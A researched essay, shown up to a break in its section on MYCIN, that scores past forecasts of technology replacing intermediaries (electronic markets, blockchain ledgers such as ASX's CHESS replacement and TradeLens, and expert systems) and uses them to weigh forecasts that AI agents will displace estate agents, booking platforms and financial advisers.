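# Failed forecasts that technology would replace intermediaries, and what they imply for the adoption of AI agents

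## Intermediaries and forecasts of their replacement

An intermediary is a person or firm that stands between two parties and does work they would otherwise do themselves, such as finding, checking, advising, executing or guaranteeing. Banks, estate agents, travel agents and financial advisers are intermediaries. Doctors are partly intermediaries too, because they stand between patients and the drugs, tests and knowledge that might help them. Intermediaries charge for their work, and people have long expected cheaper information technology to remove the need to pay them. Enthusiasts expected blockchains (ledgers that many computers maintain together, with no central record-keeper) to replace banks, expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from specialists) to replace doctors, and robo-advisers (services that choose and manage investments automatically) to replace financial advisers.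 This mostly did not happen, but forecasters now expect something similar of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user and can take actions such as paying, booking or filing.

### The work inside one house purchase

A couple in the United States who buy a $400,000 house with a mortgage may deal with half a dozen firms before they get the keys. Together, those firms do eight kinds of work.

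| Function | What it means here | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding a suitable house and a willing lender | Estate agent, listing site, mortgage broker |
| Checking | Inspecting the roof, valuing the house, confirming the seller's title and the buyers' income | Inspector, appraiser, title company, lender |
| Advice | What to offer, which loan to take | Estate agent, mortgage broker |
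| Execution | Negotiating, drawing up the contract, recording the deed | Estate agent, lawyer, title company |
| Holding money | Keeping the deposit until both sides have done what they promised | Escrow agent |
| Bearing risk | Losing money if the borrowers default, or if a stranger turns out to own the land | Lender, title insurer |
| Meeting legal duties | Disclosing loan terms, verifying identities, holding a licence | Lender, broker, estate agent |
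| Giving recourse | Paying for an error, or answering for it | Any of these firms, through insurers, licensing boards and courts |

Search, checking and advice are mostly information handling, much of which software can do. Holding money, bearing risk, meeting legal duties and giving recourse require capital, a licence or someone a court can order to pay. A couple with a perfect house-finding program still need someone to lend them $320,000. Execution falls in between because a program can draft a contract but needs authority to sign it.

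Bailey and Bakos (1997), in *An Exploratory Study of the Emerging Role of Electronic Intermediaries*, sorted the work of intermediaries into four roles: aggregation, trust, facilitation and matching. They support the case for facilitation partly by counting contacts. If each of 100 buyers contacts each of 50 sellers, they make 5,000 contacts, but if everyone goes through one broker, 150 are enough. Cheap communication removes most of that saving, but it does not reduce the need for trust. A broker expects to stay in the market for years, so cheating one customer endangers all its later business, and a buyer who will never meet the seller again can rely on that incentive.

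### Transaction costs and three possible outcomes

The usual explanation of why people pay intermediaries comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In 1937 he argued that firms exist because using a market has costs beyond the price of the goods. People have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor whether the other side complies. Economists call these transaction costs. The same reasoning applies to intermediaries, who survive as long as their fee is a smaller burden than the expense, time and risk of dealing directly. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost.

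When a technology lowers transaction costs, it can affect an intermediary in three ways, which forecasters often fail to distinguish. In disintermediation, the parties stop using an intermediary because they can deal directly or through software. For example, a couple buying a house might find the seller online and pay no estate agent. In reintermediation, old or new intermediaries return after people expected a technology to remove them. The couple might skip the agent but pay a listing site and an online closing service. In unbundling, the intermediary remains but performs fewer functions. The couple might find the house themselves and then pay an agent to negotiate. *Strategies for Internet Middlemen in the Intermediation/Disintermediation/Reintermediation Cycle* (Chircu and Kauffman, 1999) uses "reintermediation" more narrowly, for a displaced middleman that regains its former position.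 The wider sense suits forecasting better because a customer who switches to a new middleman still uses an intermediary.

### The forecasts of 1987 to 1999

The academic version of the forecast began with a claim about firms. *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986) contrasted markets, where a buyer chooses among many sellers, with hierarchies, where managers decide and the buyer has a single supplier. Markets produce more cheaply but require buyers to gather more information. Computers make that information easier to gather, so they should favour markets. The full version, published under the same title in 1987, therefore predicted "an overall shift toward proportionately more use of markets".

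Later writers traced the disintermediation thesis to this work, which is odd because in its most dramatic example an electronic market brought more business to an intermediary. Computerised reservation systems had doubled travel agents' share of airline bookings, from 35% to 70%, at the expense of the airlines' own sales departments. Malone and colleagues also looked further ahead, to "automated buyers' agents" that would compare flights by a traveller's own rules on cost, departure times and window seats.

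By 1995, the forecasts were about eliminating middlemen altogether. Robert Benjamin and Rolf Wigand described how the price of a high-quality shirt would fall by almost 62% without wholesalers and retailers (as cited in Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield's *Cybermediaries in Electronic Marketspace*, 1998). If read as a forecast, the figure counts the middlemen's whole share of the price as a saving, although someone must still hold the stock, ship shirts one at a time and accept returns. In the same year Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, gave the idea its slogan, "friction-free capitalism", in his book *The Road Ahead*. He predicted that buyers and sellers would find each other over the network, with plentiful information and low transaction costs.

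Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield (1995) quickly challenged the forecast of disintermediation in *Intermediaries and Cybermediaries*. They argued that networks would probably strengthen traditional intermediaries, and they coined the name "cybermediaries" for the new ones they expected to appear online. Suppose a producer spends $100 to reach a customer directly and $80 through an intermediary. If a network cuts the direct cost by $30, to $70, the direct route becomes cheaper. But the producer and the customer can also use the network to deal with the intermediary. If that cuts the cost of the intermediary route by $30 too, to $50, the intermediary remains cheaper. The forecast therefore needs a reason why a network would help direct dealing more than dealing through an intermediary, and its proponents seldom gave one.

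Sarkar and colleagues added that bargaining power can keep an intermediary in place even where technology would let others bypass it. Air France considered installing ticket printers at large corporate customers, who could then have avoided travel agencies. It dropped the plan for fear that the agencies would retaliate. Few passengers at the time reserved seats through Minitel, the French network that preceded the web.

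The early data were thin, with Bailey and Bakos drawing on thirteen firms that MBA students had studied for class projects. In all five types of market, firms reported that security and authentication mattered more online than in physical trade, but that combining orders for wholesale did not. These were the firms' own opinions, and there was no comparison group. Still, the reports fit the pattern in the house purchase, where one function shrank while another grew.

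The sceptics also made errors. Chircu and Kauffman expected a cycle in which an online newcomer takes customers, then a powerful established firm copies the technology and wins many of them back. Bookselling was one of their cases, with Amazon as the newcomer and Barnes & Noble as the established firm, but Amazon went on to dominate. The sceptics were right that buyers would keep using a middleman, but they were too optimistic about established firms, and that error mattered more to bookshop owners.

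Many economists also wrongly expected the internet to end price dispersion (different prices for the same thing), because it let anyone compare sellers. Shahidi and colleagues, who recount this forecast, suggest that dispersion may have persisted because searching still takes human time, which becomes more valuable as people become more productive. If that is the main reason, AI agents remove it, and the earlier forecast's failure is weak evidence against a similar forecast about agents. But Shahidi and colleagues also expect sellers to respond by obscuring prices in more elaborate ways, and agents that match buyers to specialised products could even widen the differences.

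### The forecasts for AI agents

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to gain traction first where people already hire human agents, or where large platforms such as Zillow and Airbnb grew up to match strangers. They tabulate five features of such markets:

- high stakes, as in real estate, job search and investment;
- a vast number of possible counterparties, as in dating, freelance hiring and rentals;
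- heavy effort in evaluating options, as in start-up funding, college admissions and business procurement;
- information that one side has and the other lacks, as with used cars, insurance and legal services;
- unequal experience, as when a family buys a house once in ten years from people who sell houses daily.

Nearly every advantage the table lists for AI agents concerns search, checking or advice, such as reading every document without fatigue, comparing thousands of options or monitoring many sources. It includes no example of an agent lending money or compensating a client. The table therefore supports a forecast that intermediaries' services will be unbundled better than a forecast that intermediaries will be removed.

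Other writers expect a different order. David Rothschild, an economist who discussed the paper in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, found high-stakes markets a convincing starting point while agents only support existing ways of working. He suggested that once businesses redesign the work around agents, the returns may come from frequent trades too small to be worth a person's attention. In *The automation curve in agentic commerce*, an article from the consultancy McKinsey, Mahajan, Mayer and colleagues (2026) expect consumers to hand over groceries and household basics most readily, and travel only selectively. Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates advice from delegation, which means letting an agent take the action itself. Advice is most valuable when the stakes are high, but people risk least by delegating when little is at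 stake. A forecast that agents will "enter" real estate early could therefore come true even if they only give advice.

The boldest dated claims come from *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay that the investment research firm Citrini Research wrote with Alap Shah and published on 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on how AI agents wrecked the economy, and its preface describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, travel booking platforms are an early casualty by the fourth quarter of 2026. AI agents that shop around for insurance every year eliminate the 15–20% of premiums that insurers had earned from customers who renewed without comparing prices. By March 2027, the median commission for home buyers' agents in large cities has fallen from 2.5–3% to under 1%.

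Citrini's scenario, in which the buyer's side of house sales collapses, is hard to reconcile with an argument by Shahidi and colleagues. They expect AI agents to spread more easily where preferences are simple. A seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer cares about dozens of things, from the commute to the natural light. Their argument therefore implies that the seller's side would be easier to automate.

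Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large market-making firm, wrote a rebuttal, which Fortune summarised in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Flight argued that technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first and then faster until they level off, and that a rush to automate would push up the price of computing until human labour was cheaper for some tasks. He noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. These are good arguments against 10% unemployment in 2028, but they barely address the claims about intermediaries, since buyers' agents could lose two-thirds of their commission even in an economy with full employment. The rebuttal deals with intermediaries only in a brief remark that much economic work involves liability constraints and coordination problems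 that algorithms cannot easily handle.

McKinsey's much-repeated figure of $3 trillion to $5 trillion by 2030 looks like a forecast of the same kind but is much weaker. *The agentic commerce opportunity* (Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel, 2025) presented it as a worldwide "opportunity to orchestrate revenue" in consumer retail, with $900 billion to $1 trillion of it in the United States. It covers goods but not services such as advice, insurance, mortgages and travel. It also rests on forecast adoption rates, so citing it as evidence of adoption is circular. Three months later, Mahajan and colleagues wrote that agents "could mediate" the same sum. On their scale of automation, an agent at the first level above ordinary subscriptions compares headphones but leaves the purchase to the shopper. If such spending counts as mediated, the forecast could come true without any retailer losing a sale.

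### Share prices as implied forecasts

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a sudden fall on news about AI is a forecast of sorts. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the market dip after the Citrini essay as possibly the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. The newsletter writer Linas reported in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that the Dow Jones index fell 821 points and that shares in DoorDash, the delivery company that was the essay's chief example, fell 6.6%.

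The September fall in share prices followed Meta's launch of Muse, an AI agent for consumers, on 8 September 2026. Muse connects to services such as Gmail and the restaurant-booking site OpenTable, and Meta had partnered with PayPal and with Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts. People downloaded Muse more than 902,000 times in six days, according to *Agent"重塑"服务业！Muse重燃"恐慌"，金融股"躺枪"* (Bao Yilong 鲍奕龙, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. On 22 September, the financial shares in the S&P 500 index fell 2% and the broker Charles Schwab fell 6.1%. A basket of companies that Goldman Sachs considers dependent on "consumer inertia", including Booking, Expedia and the insurer Allstate, lost 2.6%.

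If Muse were the only news, Schwab's 6.1% fall that evening could mean that investors now expected a certain loss of 6.1% of the company's future value, or equally that they saw a new one-in-eight chance of it losing half. The price does not show which they believed, or when they expected the loss. Muse was also not the only news. Reuters' *Financial stocks fall with AI and flattening yield curve in focus* (2026) also listed a shrinking gap between short-term and long-term interest rates, which hurts banks, and worries about stock-market listings linked to AI.

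Kelly (2026), in *Fear of Meta's Muse whacks share prices of financial advice firms*, reported a wide fear that AI would erode advisers' fees, which are typically about 1% of a client's assets a year. The analyst Devin Ryan, whom Kelly quotes via the Wall Street Journal, saw a further threat to the profit brokers make on cash that clients leave uninvested. An agent that moves this cash promptly would cut that income even if every client kept a human adviser. At least one large incumbent was buying the technology that was supposed to threaten firms like it. Kelly noted that Vanguard, the fund manager, had agreed to pay $4 billion for Altruist, whose tax-planning tool had set off a similar fall in these shares earlier in the year.

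### Turning a claim into something scorable

A forecast of this kind can be scored only if it specifies the intermediary, the function it will lose, a measure, a threshold and a date. "AI will replace estate agents" specifies only the intermediary. Citrini's housing claim specifies the intermediary (buyers' agents), the function (their whole service), the measure (the median commission in large cities), the threshold (1%) and the date (March 2027), but leaves undefined which cities count. Once that was settled, two people who disagree about AI could agree on the result.

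The travel claim is harder to test. The Citrini essay calls booking platforms "an early casualty" and explains that by the fourth quarter of 2026 agents could assemble a complete itinerary "faster and cheaper than any platform". This claim needs separate tests for what agents can do and what happens to the companies. The thresholds below are illustrative, since the essay gives none.

| Part | "Agents can assemble an itinerary" | "Booking platforms lose their business" |
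|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | Online booking platforms, as the standard to beat | Booking Holdings and Expedia |
| Function | Search and advice | Search, execution, payment and refunds |
| Measure | Share of realistic trip requests for which an agent finds a bookable plan sooner, and at a lower total price, than the best platform | Revenue against the same quarter a year before |
| Threshold | More than half | A fall of at least 10% |
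| Date | 31 December 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026, from results published in early 2027 |

Assembling the plan is the easier part of the capability claim. OpenAI's Operator, an agent launched in January 2025, was already helping users book travel that year. "Cheaper than any platform" is harder to achieve, because an agent that finds the same room at the same rate saves the traveller time but no money. The business claim cannot be finally judged until the companies report their results, but the September share prices offer a hint. Investors were selling Booking and Expedia for fear of agents nine days before the quarter in question began, presumably because they thought most of the damage was still to come.

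The first claim could also be true while the second is false. A traveller may plan a trip with an agent but book it on Expedia because they know its refund policy. The agent may itself book through the platform, which then loses the visit but keeps the sale. The platform may also offer its own agent. Evidence that agents are capable makes it more likely that platforms will lose business, but a forecaster still has to estimate how often capability leads to that loss. Purchases that agents complete are better evidence for this estimate than demonstrations.

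Even when we consider only the claim about business, whether a forecast was right can depend on the measure used. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 houses sell each year for $400,000 each, and every buyer uses an agent. After AI tools arrive, a fifth of buyers stop using agents, and the commission drops from 3% to 1%. The remaining agents each handle more sales, and their costs fall.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
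|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sales with a buyer's agent | 100% | 80% | Down a fifth |
| Number of agents | 100 | 50 | Down by half |
| Total commission revenue | $12 million | $3.2 million | Down 73% |
| Total costs | $9 million | $2.4 million | Down 73% |
| Profit margin | 25% | 25% | None |

In the same town, the 80% supports the prediction that buyers would still want a human agent, while the revenue supports the prediction that the trade would collapse. The evidence can conflict even more sharply in real cases. Citrini itself recalls that cash machines took over a central task of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers rose for about twenty years because branches became cheaper, which led banks to open more of them.

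The right measure depends on who is asking. A student considering becoming an estate agent needs to know the number of agents and the income per agent, which in the invented town falls from $120,000 to $64,000 before costs. A home buyer cares about the commission. A shareholder needs both revenue and margin, because a steady 25% margin on much lower revenue means much lower profit. Share of transactions is often the easiest number to find, but it is the least useful one for most of these people.

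## Scoring the blockchain forecasts

Much of a bank's work comes down to keeping a list of who owns what, and refusing anyone who tries to spend the same money twice. Digital money needs such a list because anyone can copy a file. Until 2008 the usual solution was to trust one firm with it. That year someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published a design for bitcoin, a currency whose users keep the list together. It works roughly like this:

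1. Ana wants to pay Ben one coin. She signs the payment with a secret key and sends it to the network, where anyone can check the signature and see from the existing list that she owns a coin.
2. Some of the computers on the network, known as miners, gather recent payments into a block. Each block includes a short fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old payment would break every later link in the chain.
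3. Miners race to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computing. The winner adds the next block and earns new coins and fees.
4. The other computers check the block, add it to their own copies and start on the next one. If two versions of the chain exist, they follow the one with more work behind it.

If Ana tries to pay Carla with the same coin, the other computers reject the payment. To erase her payment to Ben, she would have to redo the puzzle for that block and every later one, faster than all the other miners combined. Ben can therefore accept the coin without trusting Ana or a bank, as long as nobody controls most of the computing power.

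Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, also stores smart contracts, which are programs that move money automatically when certain conditions hold. Companies mostly built "permissioned" ledgers, which only approved members can use. These ledgers need no puzzles, but someone has to approve the members.

### The forecasts

If strangers could keep a reliable record this way, they seemed not to need firms that charge for keeping records. Santander InnoVentures (a Spanish bank's venture fund), the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the investment firm Anthemis argued this in a June 2015 paper hosted by the news site Finextra. After a share trade, a clearing house checks that the two sides' records match, a settlement system swaps the shares for money, and custodians hold the shares for their owners. The process commonly took two days. The three firms expected a shared ledger to move the shares in seconds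 or minutes, and smart contracts to do the custodians' work. They estimated that ledgers could cut banks' infrastructure costs by $15–20 billion a year by 2022.

In this forecast the banks survive and save money, while the firms that serve them lose business. A few months later the World Economic Forum's *How will blockchain technology transform financial services?* (2015) put the same estimate next to the enthusiasts' hope of "cutting out inefficient banking intermediaries", so the estimate now lent support to two different forecasts.

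The best-known forecast comes from a survey of 816 executives and experts in information technology, published in the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015). Of the respondents, 57.9% expected blockchains to store 10% of world GDP by 2025, and 73.1% expected some government to have collected tax through a blockchain by then. The average date they gave for blockchains reaching 10% of GDP was 2027, excluding everyone who answered "never".

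The GDP question was badly posed, because GDP is a yearly flow and a ledger stores a stock of assets. The survey's organisers calculated their baseline of 0.025% by dividing the value of all bitcoin, which they gave as $20 billion, by world GDP. (The true value was nearer $3.3 billion, since bitcoin then traded at about $230 and some 14.5 million coins existed.) By the same method, the 2025 threshold was almost $12 trillion. All cryptocurrencies together were worth about $3 trillion at the end of that year.

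In another paper, the World Economic Forum forecast that blockchains would add more than $1 trillion to world trade, largely by helping small firms get credit (reported in Unlock Blockchain, 2018). The forecast was based on an Asian Development Bank estimate that traders were going without $1.5 trillion of finance, a gap the bank expected to reach $2.4 trillion by 2025.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Score |
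|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchains store 10% of world GDP | 2025 | About 2.5%, nearly all of it cryptocurrency | Missed by a factor of four |
| A government collects tax through a blockchain | 2025 | Ohio took bitcoin for business taxes from 2018, through a payment firm that converted it to dollars | Met on a lenient reading, with an intermediary added |
| Banks save $15–20 billion a year | 2022 | Few systems were running, and nobody has shown savings near this size | Almost certainly missed |
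| World trade grows by over $1 trillion | None given | The finance gap had reached $2.5 trillion by 2022 | Not scorable, but unpromising |

The forecast bank savings are hard to score exactly, because nobody can observe what banks would have spent without blockchain. But McKinsey's *Blockchain's Occam problem*, written at the start of 2019, found little sign of material savings in an industry that was spending about $1.7 billion a year on experiments. It seems unlikely that savings reached the forecast level in the next three years.

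The GDP forecast got the direction right, and a several-hundredfold rise in ten years is remarkable. But most of that rise came from the price of coins that people hold as investments, and very little came from business that used to go through banks. The respondents were also too optimistic about technology in general. In the same survey, 78% expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of the cars on US roads by 2025. Some of the blockchain error therefore reflects the usual optimism of people who work in technology, not a mistake about intermediaries.

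### The Australian exchange

CHESS is the system that records who owns shares on the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) and settles trades in them. ASX's board decided in 2016 to replace it with a distributed ledger, and in 2017 the company chose a start-up, Digital Asset, to build the ledger. The project once looked like an early win for business use of the technology, according to The Block's *ASX cancels years-long blockchain settlement and clearing system project* (2022). ASX would have kept running the system, so the project could show only whether a ledger serves a clearing house better than an ordinary database does. That should have been easier to achieve than letting brokers do without a clearing house, which the project could not test.

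ASX planned to switch over in April 2023. On 10 February 2022 it told investors that the project was "progressing well", and about six weeks later it warned that a delay was likely. On 17 November 2022 it paused the work and wrote off A$245–255 million before tax. It has since admitted that the February statement was misleading, and a court fined it A$20.5 million, according to ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026). (ASIC is the Australian markets regulator, which brought the case.)

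The pause followed an independent review by the consultancy Accenture. Investor Daily's *ASIC and RBA urge ASX to address serious deficiencies in CHESS replacement* reported that the software was only 63% complete after some seven years of work. Accenture also criticised the complexity of the design and the way ASX's and Digital Asset's teams worked together. Delays and poor cooperation can cause any large computer project to fail, but one finding concerned the technology itself. Accenture concluded that combining a distributed ledger with smart contracts limited the system's speed and ability to grow, according to iTnews' *Accenture report could end ASX's blockchain vision*. McKinsey had described the general problem almost four years earlier, explaining that every computer on a typical blockchain processes every transaction, so the network can go no faster than a single computer.

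ASX then started again with conventional technology. The new clearing system cost about A$125 million and went live on 20 April 2026, after running alongside the old one for twelve weeks. Rose reported in *ASX's new computer system at long last up and running* that it handled 3.6 million trades on its first day. The A$125 million is not directly comparable with the A$250 million lost, because it bought only the clearing half of the system. ASX does not expect to deliver the settlement half until 2029, and until then the old CHESS, written in the decades-old language COBOL, will continue to handle settlement.

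ASX has also struggled with systems that don't use blockchains. A batch of settlements failed in December 2024. In September 2026 the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* (2026) raised the rating of CHESS's operational risk from "not observed" to "partly observed", but found long-standing shortfalls in governance, skills and culture. The Straits Times' *Australia’s ASX says ‘turning point’ reached after trading outages* (2026) reported that ASIC has ordered the company to hold an extra A$150 million in capital. A better-run exchange might have finished the blockchain ledger, but it would still have needed a reason to prefer a blockchain to other systems.

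### TradeLens and the Vermont land titles

TradeLens was a more plausible threat to intermediaries. The shipping line Maersk and the technology company IBM launched it in 2018 to replace the paper, phone calls and separate databases that shippers, ports, customs officers and freight forwarders use to track containers. They hoped to eliminate firms that earn money by verifying documents and reconciling records. They closed it in late 2022 because they doubted it could cover its costs.

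Feulner, Guggenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond disintermediation*, interviewed three people who knew the project and studied its presentations and talks. They found that freight forwarders and customs brokers kept their roles, while IBM and Maersk became additional gatekeepers. The two companies decided who could join, chaired the committee that set the rules and controlled changes to the software. Because no shipper wanted competitors to read its documents, IBM stored the sensitive ones and the ledger held only their cryptographic fingerprints.

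A project manager told Feulner and colleagues that TradeLens covered about 60% of the ocean freight market. But a shipment's record is useful only if everyone who handles the shipment contributes to it, so a platform can include most of the market and still have few complete records. Suppose that five parties handle each container and that 60% of each kind have joined. If they joined independently of one another, only about 8% of containers would have a complete record (0.6⁵). In practice, large carriers and large ports tend to join together, so the real share was probably higher. When Maersk announced the closure, it blamed the lack of full collaboration across the industry. Its rivals had a reason to hesitate, since joining meant relying on a platform that Maersk partly owned.

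Land registries attracted similar hopes, because a registry is little more than a trusted list. *Why Blockchain Fails* (Roberts, 2016) reports that the US state of Vermont tried keeping land titles on a blockchain and soon gave up because the technology was too complex for an in-house record. The evidence is weak, since Roberts got the example from an executive at Ripple, a company that sells blockchain payments. The account is still plausible, because a blockchain's one advantage over a database is that it lets strangers agree on a record, and a state that already keeps its own records doesn't need that.

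### What a shared ledger leaves undone

A blockchain can prove that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry was true. If a clerk records a forged deed, the ledger preserves the forgery. Nor can a blockchain verify the contents of a container, the price of a share or the identity of a borrower, so its users have to trust whoever enters those facts.

MakerDAO, the other case Feulner and colleagues studied, ran into this problem although its founders wanted as few trusted parties as possible. MakerDAO issues DAI, a digital coin meant to be worth one dollar. A user locks up ether, Ethereum's currency, in a smart contract and receives newly made DAI as a loan. If the ether loses too much value, the contract sells it. No bank takes part, so this is a real case of disintermediation. But the contract relies on outside services, called oracles, for the price of ether. To keep DAI at one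 dollar, MakerDAO began accepting USDC, a coin that its issuer, the regulated company Circle, can freeze. When MakerDAO moved into bonds and property loans, it needed trustees to hold legal title and firms to check customers' identities.

MakerDAO also does less than a bank. Its users must lock up more than they borrow, say $150 of ether for a $100 loan. A family that needs a mortgage because it can't afford to buy a house outright cannot borrow on those terms. The smart contract has taken over holding collateral, but lenders still have to judge whether someone without collateral will repay.

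Feulner and colleagues trace the new intermediaries in both cases to three causes:

- **System integrity and resilience:** someone has to repair faults, audit code and react when prices crash.
- **Boundary and interface management:** someone has to connect the ledger with laws, identities and physical goods.
- **Governance efficiency:** thousands of members cannot all study every technical proposal, so committees or large holders end up deciding.

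This list is useful, but it rests on two cases and eight interviews, mostly with people close to the projects. Feulner and colleagues also chose systems that were in operation, and a system without anyone to repair or govern it would probably not have reached that stage. So although the study explains well how intermediaries return, forecasters can't use it to estimate how often they do.

Correcting errors and recovering stolen money is another kind of work that people still do. The Santander paper listed irrevocable transactions among the attractions of ledgers. They protect sellers from bounced payments, but they also prevent someone who has sent money to a thief from reversing the payment. Most bitcoin users leave their coins with exchanges such as Coinbase or Binance, which also check identities and convert coins into ordinary money. When the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014 after the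 theft of hundreds of thousands of bitcoins, its customers had to turn to a Tokyo court, whose trustee began returning coins only in 2024. In 2016 a thief drained an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, and the victims got their money back because the developers and most users agreed to rewrite the ledger.

Smart contracts do not remove the need for trust either. In *Debunking Fintech Inside and Outside the Blockchain*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professors Kaja, Martino and Pacces point out that most people cannot read the code that governs their money, so they have to trust whoever wrote it. The professors count this reliance as a form of intermediation.

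When an exporter and an importer do not trust each other, their banks can issue a letter of credit, which promises payment once the exporter has presented the right shipping documents. In something close to an experiment, Fridgen, Radszuwill and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain Won't Kill the Banks*, built two blockchain versions of this process, one with banks and one without. They then proposed a third version that only partly removed the banks, because banks still provided flexibility, cash and help with disputes. A smart contract can pay out only money that is already in it, so without a bank the importer may have to tie up cash while the ship is at sea. And if a document contains a trivial spelling mistake, a banker can ask the importer to overlook it, whereas a program can do only what its programmer foresaw. However, all eleven interviews in the study were with experts from German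 regional state banks, who had reasons to find banks useful.

Even when a ledger would help, its members have to adopt it together. McKinsey observed that few financial companies wanted to lead development of a utility that would benefit all their competitors. The members also share the risk that the leader will fail. Australian trading firms had spent millions preparing their own systems for the new CHESS, and ASX's decision made that work useless.

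Public blockchains have a further cost, which the economist Eric Budish set out in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018). Miners compete until they spend about as much on computing as they earn. If each block pays them *p*, and rewriting the ledger takes as much computing as *α* blocks, an attack costs about *αp*. To deter a thief who could gain *V*, the network must therefore pay miners more than *V/α* for every block, whether or not anyone attacks. If an attack takes ten blocks' worth of computing and could gain $1 billion, each block must pay more than $100 million, or $14.4 billion a day at bitcoin's pace of one block every ten minutes. In late 2025 miners actually received about $300,000 a block.

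Bitcoin has nevertheless survived. One reason, according to Budish, is that miners use specialised machines that would become nearly worthless if an attack destroyed confidence in the currency, so an attacker stands to lose far more than the cost of the computing. Ethereum has replaced puzzles with deposits that the network can confiscate, which also makes attacks more expensive. Still, a bank can deter theft with locks, audits and the threat of prison, and the cost of these does not rise in proportion to the money in the vault. The argument explains why large transactions did not move to public blockchains, but not why CHESS and TradeLens failed, since their permissioned ledgers avoided the security cost by trusting known members.

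### Where blockchains did take hold

The strongest evidence in the forecasters' favor is the growth of stablecoins, which are digital coins that an issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually dollars. Their total value passed $300 billion in October 2025. That is small beside the roughly $18 trillion in US bank deposits, but the market barely existed at the time of the 2015 forecasts. People also use these coins for payments as well as for trading.

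A woman in Texas who wants to send money to her brother in Mexico can buy stablecoins on an exchange and send them to him within minutes, and he can sell them for pesos on another exchange. The banks that would otherwise have passed the payment along lose their fees. The payment now relies on two exchanges and an issuer, which holds the reserves, redeems the coins and can freeze them. Two issuers, Tether and Circle, account for more than four-fifths of the market, and since July 2025 a US law, the GENIUS Act, has specified the reserves they must hold. Some banks have lost business, but the customer deals with at least as many intermediaries as before.

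In securities, the incumbents are adopting the technology themselves. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), whose depository holds roughly $100 trillion of securities for the US market, is the kind of institution that the Santander paper expected ledgers to make unnecessary. In December 2025 the staff of the US securities regulator cleared the way for DTCC to issue blockchain tokens for large-company shares, index funds and government bonds that it already holds, and DTCC planned to start in the second half of 2026. Even ASX has returned to the idea. *ASX eyes bond repo clearing and tokenised collateral* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported in October that the exchange was considering tokens for the assets that traders pledge as security.

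These plans could still make the World Economic Forum's most famous forecast come true without removing any intermediaries. If DTCC put an eighth of its holdings on a blockchain, the total would pass 10% of world GDP, perhaps not long after 2027, the average date given in the survey.

### Which barrier mattered most

The corporate projects stopped mainly because of integration cost. TradeLens needed whole industries to connect their old systems to a new one, and the CHESS replacement became too complex to finish. Regulation played a smaller part. Australian regulators wanted ASX to replace CHESS as soon as it safely could, according to an earlier edition of the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities*. They also insisted that the new system be as reliable as the old one, which made it harder to build. Trust and liability mattered more to ordinary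 cryptocurrency users. Software would not refund them, and most preferred to have a company look after their coins.

A reasonable forecaster might be about 70% confident that integration cost was the largest of the four barriers in the corporate projects, and little more than 50% confident that it was the largest for blockchains as a whole. The evidence is a few famous failures that outsiders know mainly from insiders' accounts, and several things went wrong at once in each.

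A rival explanation, which involves none of the four barriers, is that blockchains often offered too little. McKinsey noted that banks were already speeding up international payments through SWIFT, their existing messaging network, and that many blockchain trials added little to what ordinary cloud software could do. Companies will take on expensive integration work if the gain is large enough, so blockchain's history is a poor guide to technologies that offer much more than better record-keeping.

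## Scoring the expert-system forecasts

The builders of expert systems tried to copy a specialist's judgement into a program, so that a country doctor or a junior clerk could get advice that otherwise required a scarce and expensive expert. The best-known expert system is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis.

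### How MYCIN worked

MYCIN's knowledge took the form of if-then rules, about 450 of them by the end. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives one that amounts to this:

> **If** the organism's identity is uncertain, and it is gram-negative (it turns pink in a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow in air, **then** there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

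The 0.8 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). For evidence in favour of a conclusion, it is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

*CF ≈ (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)*

If a doctor already thought the family was 30% likely, the rule would raise that to 86%, because 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.86. Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist on the project, later admitted that the theory behind these numbers was flawed. The numbers mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave untreated (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984, *Major Lessons from This Work*). This mattered little in practice because the specialists needed only four or five grades of strength.

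A consultation ran backwards from its goal:

1. To recommend a treatment, the program had to know which organisms were probably present.
2. It looked up every rule whose "then" part dealt with an organism's identity.
3. For each condition in those rules, it searched for other rules that could settle the matter. If it found none, it asked the doctor, for example, what the stain had shown.
4. It combined the evidence for each organism on a list of 120 and chose drugs to cover those that were likely or dangerous enough to matter.

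The doctor could ask why the program wanted a piece of information, and it would display the rule it was working on.

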